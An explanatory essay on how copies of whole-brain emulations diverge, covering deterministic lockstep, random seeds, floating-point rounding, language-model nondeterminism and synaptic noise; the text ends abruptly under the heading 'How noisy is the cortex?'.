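# How quickly copied minds diverge after duplication

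## Copied minds and what it means for them to diverge

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a mind as software. It would involve scanning a particular brain in fine detail and turning the scan into a computer model that, when run, should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Later writers mostly start from the version of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In science fiction, it is called "uploading". A mind running as software would be easy to copy, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

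Two copies of such a mind would start out identical. They might then stay identical indefinitely, or diverge over years or within a fraction of a second, depending on how people run them and what counts as a difference.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its individual connections measures about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 nerve cells identified in it. A whole brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Even the hopeful forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, "not in the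 next few years". So any claim about how quickly copied minds diverge rests on analogy with simulated brain tissue, experiments on people and animals, or the behaviour of ordinary programs.

### Emulations, states and copies

An emulation is software that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain as well as its outward behaviour, while a simulation matches only the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

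The term "digital twin" can blur what counts as a copied mind. In November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people. Such a model learns from blood flow and magnetic fields, measured at a much coarser scale than single cells, and copying it would not copy anyone. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, whose review The Brighter Side of News reported on, wants to reserve the term for a model of one specific person that is kept up to date with new measurements of that person's brain. Those measurements would correct the twin when it drifted, whereas a running emulation gets no such corrections.

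Understanding what copying an emulation involves takes only a little neuroscience. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, each keep a voltage across their outer membrane, called the membrane potential. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and when their combined effect brings it to a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. Spikes pass from cell to cell at synapses. Each synapse has a strength, the size of the voltage change that an incoming signal produces in the receiving cell. Strengths change with use, sometimes for moments and sometimes for much longer, and the lasting changes are a large part of how a brain learns.

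An emulation stores membrane potentials, synaptic strengths and any chemical concentrations the model includes, and it has rules for updating these variables from one moment to the next. The full set of variables is its state. The state, together with future inputs and random numbers, determines what the emulation does next. Saving the state means writing all of these variables to storage. A copy is one of several runs that start from the same saved state.

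Copying an emulation in this sense produces two minds that are identical at first, whereas scanning a brain to make an emulation loses information. The scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom discuss would capture the brain's structure but not its activity. Anything the brain held only as ongoing firing, such as the contents of working memory, would be lost, and they expected the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. The emulation would therefore differ from the original brain from the start.

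Neuroscientists already copy states in this way on a small scale. In *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018) used a detailed simulation of a small circuit of cortex, the brain's outer layer. The fuller account, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, describes how they ran the simulation to a chosen moment, saved its full dynamical state, then resumed twice from that point with different sequences of random numbers. Although the two runs had identical pasts, their membrane potentials diverged rapidly. The circuit is nowhere near a mind, but anyone who copied an emulation would do much the same thing.

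Copied minds diverge as the differences between them grow. Divergence concerns only how similar the copies are, which is a separate question from whether they are the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has all his qualities but is not him, since Chalmers would survive if somebody killed the twin. He also imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Whether DigiDave is Dave is a dispute about personal identity, and Chalmers has no settled view on it. Somebody could in principle measure how similar the two are an hour later without resolving that dispute.

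### A brain and its duplicate fall out of step

*Where Am I?* (1978), a comic story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives a vivid account of copies diverging. Surgeons move the narrator's brain, Yorick, into a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio. Without telling him, they have also built a computer duplicate of it called Hubert. Brain and program receive the same signals from the body, and technicians compare their outputs, which stay "identical and synchronous" for days and even weeks. The narrator gets a switch that selects which of the two controls his body, and he notices no change when he flips it, even in the middle of a sentence.

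Then he flips the switch during a lecture and somebody else starts talking. The new speaker explains that about two weeks earlier the brains had drifted "just a bit out of sync". The difference then "snowballed", because the same input was now reaching two brains in slightly different states. Only one of them controlled the body. The other has spent two weeks hearing his own voice say things he did not mean, and is close to a nervous breakdown.

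Dennett never explains what started the drift. His narrator admits that matching outputs did not prove the technicians had copied the brain's functional structure. Similarly, two copies can give the same answers while their internal states already differ, as long as the difference has not yet affected their outputs. The story is also right that a tiny difference can lead to very unequal lives. After the split, both brains still receive identical sensations, but only one can act on them.

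The far-fetched part is the weeks of perfect agreement between living tissue and a program. Sandberg and Bostrom explain why in a footnote.

### Why an emulation cannot track its original exactly

The footnote describes a system as a state x that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t)).

I is the input, f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and g gives the output for each state. A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It starts with a small error, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, and receives the same inputs. On the strict definition, it simulates the first system if its state stays within a fixed tolerance of the original's, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, and its output matches. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f up to a relabelling of the states, which ensures that the matching output is not an accident of how G was written.

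Chaotic systems fail this test. They are deterministic, but very small differences in their state grow exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the difference doubles at regular intervals. A starting error one billionth of the tolerance will reach the tolerance after about thirty doublings, and an error a thousand times smaller will take only about ten more. A more precise scan therefore delays the divergence but cannot prevent it. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and they conclude that the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics and is not strictly simulable.

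They avoid this problem by relaxing the standard. The brain is already noisy, and the noise does not prevent meaningful brain states from evolving. A "softer" emulation, with errors smaller than that noise, would in practice be indistinguishable from one of the courses the original could have taken. They therefore hold that emulations may behave differently from each other and from the original because of noise or chaos, but stay "within the range of what one would expect from the original" if it had met with the same noise or chaos.

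This is a definition of success, and nobody has been able to test whether an emulation would meet it. It assumes scale separation, meaning that the brain's larger-scale workings do not depend on its smallest details. It also does not specify how wide the range is. Someone thinking of leaving her job might resign on Tuesday or stay another ten years, and neither would surprise people who know her.

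When the same equations are applied to two copies rather than to an emulation and its original, the starting error ε₂ is zero. If both copies apply the same rule to the same state with the same input at each step, their states are equal after the first step and therefore after every later one, however chaotic the rule. Copies that match at every step in this way are in lockstep. Chaos can only enlarge an existing difference, so something else has to differ before the copies can diverge.

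### Neural activity, behaviour and character

Once copies do differ, the size of the difference depends on where one looks.

Neural activity is the finest level at which to compare copies. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* measures the root-mean-square deviation between two runs started from the same saved state. It squares the difference between a neuron's membrane potentials in the two runs, averages the squares over a short time bin, takes the square root, and then averages the result over neurons. The deviation began at zero, rose, and levelled off at the value found between runs that had never shared a saved state. At that point the two runs have completely diverged, meaning that they are no more alike from moment to moment than two unrelated runs of the same tissue. A second measure, correlation, is 1 when two potentials rise and fall in perfect proportion and close to 0 when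 they are unrelated.

The natural way to measure divergence in behaviour is to ask both copies the same question many times, or many questions once each, and count how often their answers match. This agreement rate needs a baseline, because copies with unrelated neural activity will still often agree. If a person would answer yes with probability p, two copies deciding independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 98% when p is 0.99.

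Character, meaning memories, traits and values, is the slowest level to diverge. One could compare which events both copies remember, how they score on a personality questionnaire, and how they rank the things they care about. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion, an emulation of an individual keeps most of the original brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's activity more than any other brain's. This suggests a rough test, in which two copies still have the same character as long as each resembles the other more than it resembles anyone else. Copies could probably pass this test for a very long time, so detecting early changes would require finer comparisons.

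Suppose someone copies an emulated woman while she waits for a kettle to boil, and gives the copies different random numbers. A minute later, one has a tune in her head and the other is wondering whether she missed a dentist's appointment. Neuron by neuron, their activity is no more alike than it would be in two unrelated minutes of her life. But both make their tea with milk and no sugar, as she has for thirty years, and both went to the same school and dislike the same brother-in-law. No questionnaire would find a difference in their character, and by tomorrow neither may remember that minute. People who claim that copies diverge almost at once and people who claim that copies stay the same for years could both be describing her, if the first group means neural activity and the second means character.

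### The slot machine

Corry Shores, a philosopher then at the Catholic University of Leuven, is less confident that character would stay the same. In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), he asks what a faithful copy of a slot machine would be. If engineers duplicate every relevant physical property, the copy will give the same results as the original, and anyone who owns the copy can know the original's results in advance. The unpredictability that made it a slot machine is then gone. If the copy instead produces its own unpredictable results, it keeps that property, but its results no longer match the original's.

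Shores thinks brains have a worse form of the same problem. He cites findings that neural noise is "1/f" noise, in which slow fluctuations carry much of the power, and follows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in calling such randomness "wild". Extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve, and the effects of one event can last unpredictably long. Shores writes that two minds subject to this could "veer off wildly", and that an attempt to emulate a person might produce a different person.

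The 1/f spectrum of neural noise doesn't support that conclusion. The spectrum describes how fluctuations are divided between slow and fast ones, and noise with that spectrum can still follow a bell curve. Also, if neural noise alone could turn a copy into a different person, it should do the same to people with biological brains, but their friends still recognise them after years of living with that noise.

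Whoever runs copied minds as software can choose whether the copies have the same random noise. A program normally gets its random numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom expected such numbers to be an adequate substitute for the brain's noise if the sequence is long enough before it repeats. Two copies get the same noise if they share a seed and different noise if they don't. Both pairs are faithful by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

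When noise is included, the footnote's rule becomes x(t+1) = f(I(t), N(t), x(t)), where N(t) stands for the random numbers used at step t. Four factors then determine how fast copies diverge. The first is computation, meaning whether the machines carry out the same f on both copies down to the last digit. The second is noise, meaning whether N(t) is the same for both. The third is amplification, the speed at which f enlarges an existing difference. The fourth is input, everything a copy sees, hears and is told. In the simulated cortex of Nolte and colleagues, any combination of noise sources or tiny disturbances set off chaotic divergence, and noise at the synapses had the largest effect on its speed. Yet strong signals from the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory information reaches the cortex, could still make neurons spike at reliable times. Input can therefore drive copies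 apart when it differs and hold them closer together when they share it.

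## When identical software stays in lockstep, and what breaks it

Two copies of an emulation stay in lockstep as long as they start from the same saved state and the update rule f receives the same input and random numbers for both at every step. This follows by induction. The copies are equal at step 0, and if they are equal at any step t, f gives them equal states at step t+1.

Deterministic copies that receive identical inputs stay in lockstep even if their dynamics are chaotic, because chaos amplifies existing differences and the copies start with none. Two such copies of a hesitant man could spend a simulated month deciding whether to sell his house, change their minds eleven times, and phone the estate agent at the same step.

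If two copies differ briefly and then reach exactly the same state, they are in lockstep again from that point, because the argument applies from any step at which their states are equal. Single numbers often converge this way, when two slightly different values round to the same result. But an emulation has so many variables that an exact match would be extremely unlikely once a difference had spread.

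In practice, people can break each of the conditions without noticing. For example, a complete saved state includes not only voltages and synaptic strengths but also the spikes still travelling between neurons and the random number generator's position in its sequence. Buffered random numbers are easier to overlook. According to the documentation of Brian 2, a simulator for networks of spiking neurons, one of its modes generates random numbers in advance and stores them in a buffer, so a user who resets the seed with the wrong command may get another 10,000 numbers from the old buffer before the new seed takes effect. An engineer who saved an emulation's state without a buffer like this would restart the copy with different noise.

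### Inputs that arrive on the same step

Inputs have to match in timing as well as content. Brain simulators often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Suppose two copies are listening to the same room through microphones when somebody rings the doorbell. The sound reaches copy A at step 50,000 and copy B at step 50,001, because B's data took a slightly longer route through the network. The proof no longer applies from step 50,000, when only A's input contains the sound, although no human listener could detect the delay.

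Engineers could avoid this by having the program attach a step number to every input and make each copy wait until it has the input for its next step. The signals wouldn't have to reach both machines at the same instant. B could run at half A's speed, or sit on a disk for a year, and would still go through exactly the same states as A.

Some inputs are easy to overlook. A clock reading is an input, so two copies that check the date a day apart receive different inputs. Telling one of them that it is copy B also gives it a different input.

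Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines simulated minds living in identical virtual realities, so no input comes from outside the program. If two identical deterministic computers run the whole program, mind and world together, from the same initial conditions, they go through the same sequence of states. Both copies can act as well as perceive, because each has its own world and the two worlds respond identically. This would be hard to arrange in a physical room, where two copies with robot bodies would see from different places because they cannot stand on the same spot.

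### Random numbers that repeat

Copies of an emulation that includes random noise can still run in lockstep if they share a seed. In NEST, a widely used simulator of networks of spiking neurons, a single seed controls all the randomness in a simulation. Users can set it to any whole number from 1 to about 2.1 billion. If they don't, NEST uses a built-in default, and every simulation they launch gets the same noise. Copies of an emulation that ran on similar software would share their noise unless somebody gave them different seeds.

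The way the program hands out random numbers also matters. Suppose it draws them from one running sequence, and the next few are 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. In one copy, synapses P, Q and R draw in turn and get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. In the other copy, some tiny difference has made one neuron fire an extra spike, and the synapse that the spike reaches draws just after P. That synapse takes 0.2, so Q gets 0.9 and R gets 0.4. Every later draw also shifts by one place, so every synapse that uses this sequence receives different noise from then on, although the seeds are the same and the copies had differed by only one spike.

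A different method computes each number from its address:

n = R(seed, synapse number, time step).

R scrambles the three whole numbers so thoroughly that the result looks random. Since the random numbers don't come from a queue, an extra draw at one synapse doesn't change the numbers drawn at the others. The extra spike still ends lockstep, but the copies keep sharing the same noise, so the difference between them can grow only through the network's own dynamics. NEST already offers two generators that can work this way, Philox and Threefry, but it still uses them to supply running streams of numbers.

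Large simulations cannot draw all their random numbers from a single stream, because thousands of processors would have to wait for each other. For planning purposes, NEST's developers assume that each neuron uses four random numbers in every 0.1-millisecond step. At that rate, a network with the human brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 3.4 quadrillion numbers per simulated second. NEST gives a separate stream to each "virtual process", its unit of parallel work. For a fixed number of virtual processes, it should produce identical results however the user spreads them over machines. The guide to randomness for another simulator, NEURON, sets a stricter standard, explaining how to write models that give the same results on serial or parallel hardware with any number of processors.

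Even the same seed and the same number of processes may not be enough to keep two copies in lockstep. NEST relies on the C++ standard library to turn raw random numbers into bell-curve noise, for example. Different versions of that library use different algorithms, so NEST's results can depend on which compiler the user has installed. Brian 2 does not guarantee the same random numbers across its own versions. An operator could therefore end lockstep by installing a routine software update on only one copy's machine, without altering either mind.

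### Rounding and the order of addition

The rule f may be exact on paper, but a computer carries it out with limited precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, and the machine rounds away the rest. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Writing 10^16 + 1 exactly takes 17 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10^16. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1.

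Even in an ordinary sum, a computer can get a different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a test with eight numbers whose true total is zero. The test program shuffled and added them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of zero.

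In *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum*, Bogdan, Marcinnò and colleagues (2021) simulated a small volume of mouse cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement. In their model, each Purkinje cell, a type of large neuron, collects signals from nearly 29,000 synapses on average. If those signals come from many processors and the program adds each one as it arrives, the order of addition depends on network traffic, which varies between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. For a membrane potential near −65 millivolts, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are only about 10^−14 millivolts apart, so a rounding error is biologically tiny. But it still leaves two copies in different states, and chaotic dynamics can enlarge the difference.

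Programmers can prevent this by sorting the signals into a fixed order before adding them. Whole-number arithmetic also works, because integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the memory set aside for it.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how rounding affects a large program in everyday use, a language model. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how freely it chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

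The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random matched in full less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". If the runs had differed only at that token, two picked at random would still have matched about 98% of the time, so most pairs must have diverged later.

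Thinking Machines Lab found that language models, when they write text, hardly ever add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Such variation is a common explanation for why identical software produces different results. It can occur because graphics chips, which do most of this work, have many cores that calculate at once. If a hundred cores all add to one running total, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The lab also had a graphics chip repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, and the results were identical down to the last bit.

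The answers differed because the server processed each question in a batch with other people's requests. The size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them, even though the server would repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

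Emulations on shared machines could run into the same trouble. If an operator processed fifty of them together during the day and twenty at night, the last digits of one person's brain state might depend on how many others were running. The 102 matching tokens are a poor guide to how long emulations would take to differ visibly. Taking the most probable token hides small errors until two candidates are nearly tied, and a biography of Feynman may go a hundred tokens without a near-tie. A neuron's threshold can hide small errors in the same way, but among billions of neurons, some will be extremely close to their thresholds at any moment.

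### Different machines, faulty machines

The strongest evidence that brain-like software can stay in lockstep comes from *Reproducing Polychronization*, in which researchers reimplemented a published network of spiking neurons in the simulator NEST. The network learns as it runs, with each synapse changing strength according to the relative timing of spikes in the two cells it connects. The first version came close, but its learning rule was off by one millisecond. A later version was bit-for-bit identical to the original. In the last ten seconds of five simulated hours, the neurons shown in the paper were still firing at the same moments in both programs. The result covers one network with far less detail than a brain emulation would have, but it shows that hours of learning need not produce any difference.

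Getting two programs to match closely takes work, and most neuroscientists accept a looser match. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* distinguishes replication from reproduction. Replication means running the original model again with its own software, and should aim for bit-identical results. Reproduction means rewriting the model in a different framework and getting statistically the same results. Even replication can fail if nobody recorded the random seed, or if the random numbers depend on the software version or the hardware.

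Specialised chips usually match ordinary computers only statistically, not spike for spike. *neuroAIx-Framework* describes a system designed to be deterministic, so that it gives the same results every time. The paper compares it with NEST, a simulator for ordinary computers, on a model of a small circuit of cortex. The hardware produced 222,545,972 spikes and NEST produced 221,532,831, a difference of 0.46%. Two differently initialised versions of the circuit on the same machine differed by more than 1%. But the hardware adds up synaptic signals in a 32-bit format, and small errors accumulate until some neuron fires one step early or late and disturbs many others. The designers therefore did not expect individual spikes to match. Total spike counts are a poor test of lockstep, because two copies could have unrelated activity from moment to moment and still fire about the same number of spikes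 in an hour.

Bogdan and colleagues ran their cerebellum model, with about 97,000 neurons, on SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small processor cores for simulating spiking neurons. Their results also agreed with NEST's on average firing rates, spike timing, and how individual membrane potentials changed over time, but lockstep requires an exact match at every step. SpiNNaker's cores have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for fractional numbers, so the programs use numbers with a fixed number of decimal places. Sums then come out the same in any order, but rounding differs from NEST's. The cores also don't share a single clock, and when too many messages reach a router at once, it can drop some and resend them later. A message that arrives after its step has finished would leave the receiving neuron in a different state than if it had arrived on time.

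Two copies on identical machines may stay equal where two copies on different machines would not. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect competing companies to host emulations and to let people move between them if the models are similar enough. The companies would have reasons to choose different time steps and numerical precision. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation, and some neural models save money by storing numbers in 8 bits or fewer. Lower precision also saves memory. According to *Brian2GeNN*, which describes software for simulating neurons on graphics chips, each synapse takes about 8 bytes in single precision and 12 in double. If someone moved her copy to a cheaper host, the two would probably fall out of lockstep at the first time step, even if both hosts were excellent.

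Analog hardware practically rules out lockstep. It represents a neuron's voltage with a physical voltage in a circuit. Linssen and Koene list electrical noise, variation between components and unwanted coupling between neighbouring parts among the limits of such hardware. The noise differs from machine to machine, and nobody can replay it from a seed. An engineer could not even set two analog chips to exactly the same state.

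Digital hardware can also make mistakes. A memory cell may flip from 0 to 1, or a worn processor may return a wrong sum without reporting an error. Any one machine might do this very rarely, but an emulation would probably run on many machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine makes one undetected error in ten years. An emulation spread over 10,000 machines would then have one about every nine hours. Many of these errors would be harmless because they would hit data that the program was about to overwrite. The others would end lockstep between two copies without any visible sign, even if the operators had done everything else right.

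### What lockstep costs, and who would want it

Enforcing determinism slows software down. Thinking Machines Lab timed a server answering 1,000 short requests. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a smaller average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another program for running language models. SGLang can also set a seed for each request, so that answers repeat exactly even when the program picks words at random. If emulations slowed down by a similar amount, hardware that could run 100 ordinary copies could run about 74 deterministic ones at the same speed. That assumption is very uncertain, because simulated neurons use different calculations from language models, and nobody has had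 to serve emulations to customers.

Some people would accept the drawbacks of deterministic software so that they could recover the time since their last backup. Linssen and Koene imagine hosts offering backups at different intervals, so that an emulation could restart from an earlier version after a disaster. If a host running ordinary software crashed at noon and restored an emulation from a midnight backup, she would lose twelve hours of experience. With deterministic software and a log of her inputs stored elsewhere, the host could replay those hours exactly and return her to her state just before the crash. At ten times normal speed, this would take 72 minutes. Without determinism, the replay would diverge from what had happened. She might respond differently to a friend's remark, and the friend's recorded replies would no longer make sense.

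The same property lets two machines check each other by running an emulation in lockstep and comparing a short numerical fingerprint of its state every thousand steps. A mismatch reveals a fault, and a third machine would show which of the two was wrong. NEST already makes a similar check on a small scale, testing during a simulation whether random number streams that should be identical across processes are still in step. An auditor could also rerun a saved stretch of an emulation's life to confirm that a log of its actions was genuine. This would be a useful safeguard but an alarming invasion of privacy, because the rerun would reproduce the emulation's every thought as well.

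Lockstep is useful when the second copy serves as a check on the first, but it would be of little use to people who want more work done. Two copies of a programmer in lockstep would write the same program with the same bugs, using twice the computing time. To get two different programs, someone has to give the copies different instructions, which ends lockstep at the first step where the instructions differ. People would therefore deliberately make most copies diverge soon after creating them.

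### One experience or two

Bostrom asks whether copies running in lockstep have one experience or two. On the view he calls Duplication, two conscious brains in identical states have separate experiences that feel exactly alike. On the rival view, Unification, they share one. His main argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, so there would seem to be no moral objection to doing it, which he finds implausible. He adds that if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, and Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any new pain or pleasure. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a story in which a surgeon swaps the parts of two identical brains one by one until each brain lies where the other was. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching streams of experience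 throughout, whichever brain ends up where. His case rests mostly on how bad the consequences of Unification look, so someone willing to accept them could still defend the view. That person would also have to accept that one rounding error, once it changed what a copy felt, could turn one experience into two.

Bostrom imagines a computer whose logic gates give the right output only 99% of the time, but which by luck runs a conscious program without a mistake, going through the same sequence of states as a perfect machine. He doubts that there is a sharp level of reliability at which experience begins, and suggests that such a machine might produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, which would feel no different from the inside. If he is right, two copies could match at every step and still produce fewer than two whole experiences.

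## Random noise in neurons and synapses

Two copies of an emulation that use different random seeds have private noise, meaning random variation that differs between them. A faithful emulation would be about as noisy as the original brain, so how much this noise separates the copies depends on how noisy brains are.

### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise in a brain comes from heat, which keeps the brain's molecules jostling each other. Sandberg and Bostrom put the energy of this thermal noise at about 4.2 × 10^−21 joules. They think an emulation could ignore smaller energy differences, except in isolated parts of the system or on timescales too short for heat to act.

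Heat directly changes a neuron's voltage by only a tiny amount, typically √(E/C), where E is the thermal energy and C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. For a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a plausible value for a neuron, this is about 6 microvolts. A spike in one cortical neuron typically moves the voltage of a neuron it connects to by about 0.46 millivolts, some 70 times as much. That is the median for one common type of connection across mice, rats, macaques and humans in *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*.

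Heat matters more when it acts on single proteins. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the membrane, and each is either open or shut. Voltage affects how likely a channel is to be open, but random molecular motion affects exactly when it opens or shuts. If a neuron has 10,000 channels of one kind and each is open half the time, about 5,000 will be open at any moment, give or take 50, or 1%. With only 100 channels, the typical deviation is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Channel noise is therefore worst where few channels carry the current. Because of this noise, some inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, spike irregularly even under a constant current. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* simulated a circuit of 31,346 neurons, 1,137 of which were these irregular neurons. The models of the other neurons matched laboratory recordings without including channel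 noise.

Synapses are noisier because so few molecules take part in each transmission that their random behaviour doesn't average out. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle, a packet of chemical transmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. According to *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates*, one spike typically releases either one vesicle or none. If none fuses, the receiving neuron gets no signal. A vesicle holds a few thousand molecules of glutamate, the most common transmitter, and they clear from the gap in less than a millisecond.

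Vesicles also sometimes fuse when no spike has arrived, sending the receiving neuron a small signal. Neuroscientists call this spontaneous release. *Frequency of Spontaneous Neurotransmission at Individual Boutons* used a fluorescent glutamate sensor to watch single synapses in cultured rat neurons, and found that the frequency of spontaneous release at a synapse corresponds to the number of vesicles it has ready for release.

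Sandberg and Bostrom point out that so few molecules regulate certain genes that a single chance interaction can affect whether a gene turns on. If the gene turns on in one copy and stays off in another, the difference could matter for much longer than a failed synaptic transmission, which affects a neuron for some milliseconds.

In the simulated circuit, synaptic noise outweighed channel noise even in the neurons that fire irregularly. Any other noise source would have had to change a neuron's voltage by more than about 1 millivolt to make the runs diverge faster than synaptic noise did.

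### How often synapses fail

Neuroscientists usually measure release in slices of brain that they keep alive in a dish. Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, studied connections between large neurons in slices from mature mice. The median release probability was 0.50 in the prefrontal cortex, which handles more abstract processing, and 0.66 in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. These figures apply to a single release site, and one neuron usually contacts another at several. If each of N sites releases with probability p, the whole connection fails with probability

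F = (1 − p)^N.

The prefrontal connections had about two sites, so the formula predicts failure about a quarter of the time. The somatosensory connections had about eight and should almost never fail. The recorded failure rates were 16% and roughly zero.

Release seems to be much less likely in a living brain than in slices. *The low synaptic release probability in vivo* (2010) infers this from how synapses respond to repeated spikes. If every spike used up half of the ready vesicles, fewer would be left for a second spike soon afterwards, and the response would be weaker. In living animals, the response depends relatively little on recent activity, so each spike probably releases few vesicles. Living brains have less calcium outside the cells than the usual slice preparations do, and their neurons are more active. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* cites an estimate of about 10%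 in living animals for a type of connection that measures about 50% in slices. Other methods give higher numbers. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* uses measurements and a model of the brain's energy use to estimate 45% for the visual cortex of adult rats and 31% for that of adult cats.

Pala and Petersen (2015), in *In Vivo Measurement of Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Connectivity and Synaptic Transmission*, measured how often synapses failed to transmit spikes in anaesthetised mice. They made a single excitatory neuron light-sensitive, triggered its spikes with millisecond flashes, and recorded from nearby inhibitory neurons. Connections onto one type of inhibitory neuron failed 27% of the time, and those onto another type failed 68% of the time. When the excitatory neuron fired five spikes in quick succession, the fifth response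 in the less reliable type was about nine times as large as the first. A synapse's release probability therefore depends on its recent activity, which an emulation would have to save as part of its state.

Human synapses may fail less often than rodent synapses. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, each active zone, the patch of membrane where vesicles fuse, has about six release sites in humans and about 1.6 in rats. If each site had a 10% chance of releasing a vesicle, a human synapse with six sites would release at least one about 47% of the time.

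### Disagreements between two copies

The simulated circuit has about 36 million synapses, which is a convenient size for estimating how quickly private noise affects two copies. Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second and releases with probability 0.1. The copies start in the same state, so the same spikes arrive at first, but each copy draws its own random numbers. They disagree at a synapse if A releases and B fails, or the other way round. The probability of this is

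0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Across 36 million spikes a second, that makes about 6.5 million disagreements a second. The first would come after about 0.15 microseconds on average. A simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have around 650 in its first step.

With private noise and the slice value of 0.5, the copies would disagree at half of all spikes, or 18 million times a second. The lower probability, 0.1, produces fewer disagreements but also far fewer shared releases. Both copies release at only 1% of spikes, while at least one releases at 19%. So at about 95% of the spikes that cause any release, only one copy releases.

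These disagreements matter less to any one neuron, because it adds up signals from many synapses. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* gives about 10,000 spines, the small protrusions where most excitatory synapses sit, for one common type of mouse neuron. If each spine carries one synapse that receives one spike a second, about 200 spikes reach the neuron in 20 milliseconds, roughly the time over which it adds signals together. The copies disagree at about 36 of them. Sometimes the extra vesicle is in A and sometimes in B, so most of the differences cancel, like heads and tails in 36 coin tosses. The typical net difference is √36, or six vesicles, compared with about 20 received by each copy.

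Over one second, each copy of the neuron receives about 1,000 vesicles, and the typical net difference between the copies is √1,800, or about 42. This is about 4% of the total, compared with 30% over 20 milliseconds. Human neurons of the same type have about 30,000 spines, so their difference over 20 milliseconds would be about 17%.

This averaging reduces the noise only relative to the total signal. If one vesicle moves the voltage by 0.2 millivolts, six extra vesicles still move it by about 1.2 millivolts. That would make no difference to a neuron far below its threshold but could trigger a spike in one about to fire. In models of "balanced" networks, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, which leaves neurons close enough to threshold for small fluctuations to affect whether they fire. The network can then amplify a single extra spike.

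### How noisy is the cortex?

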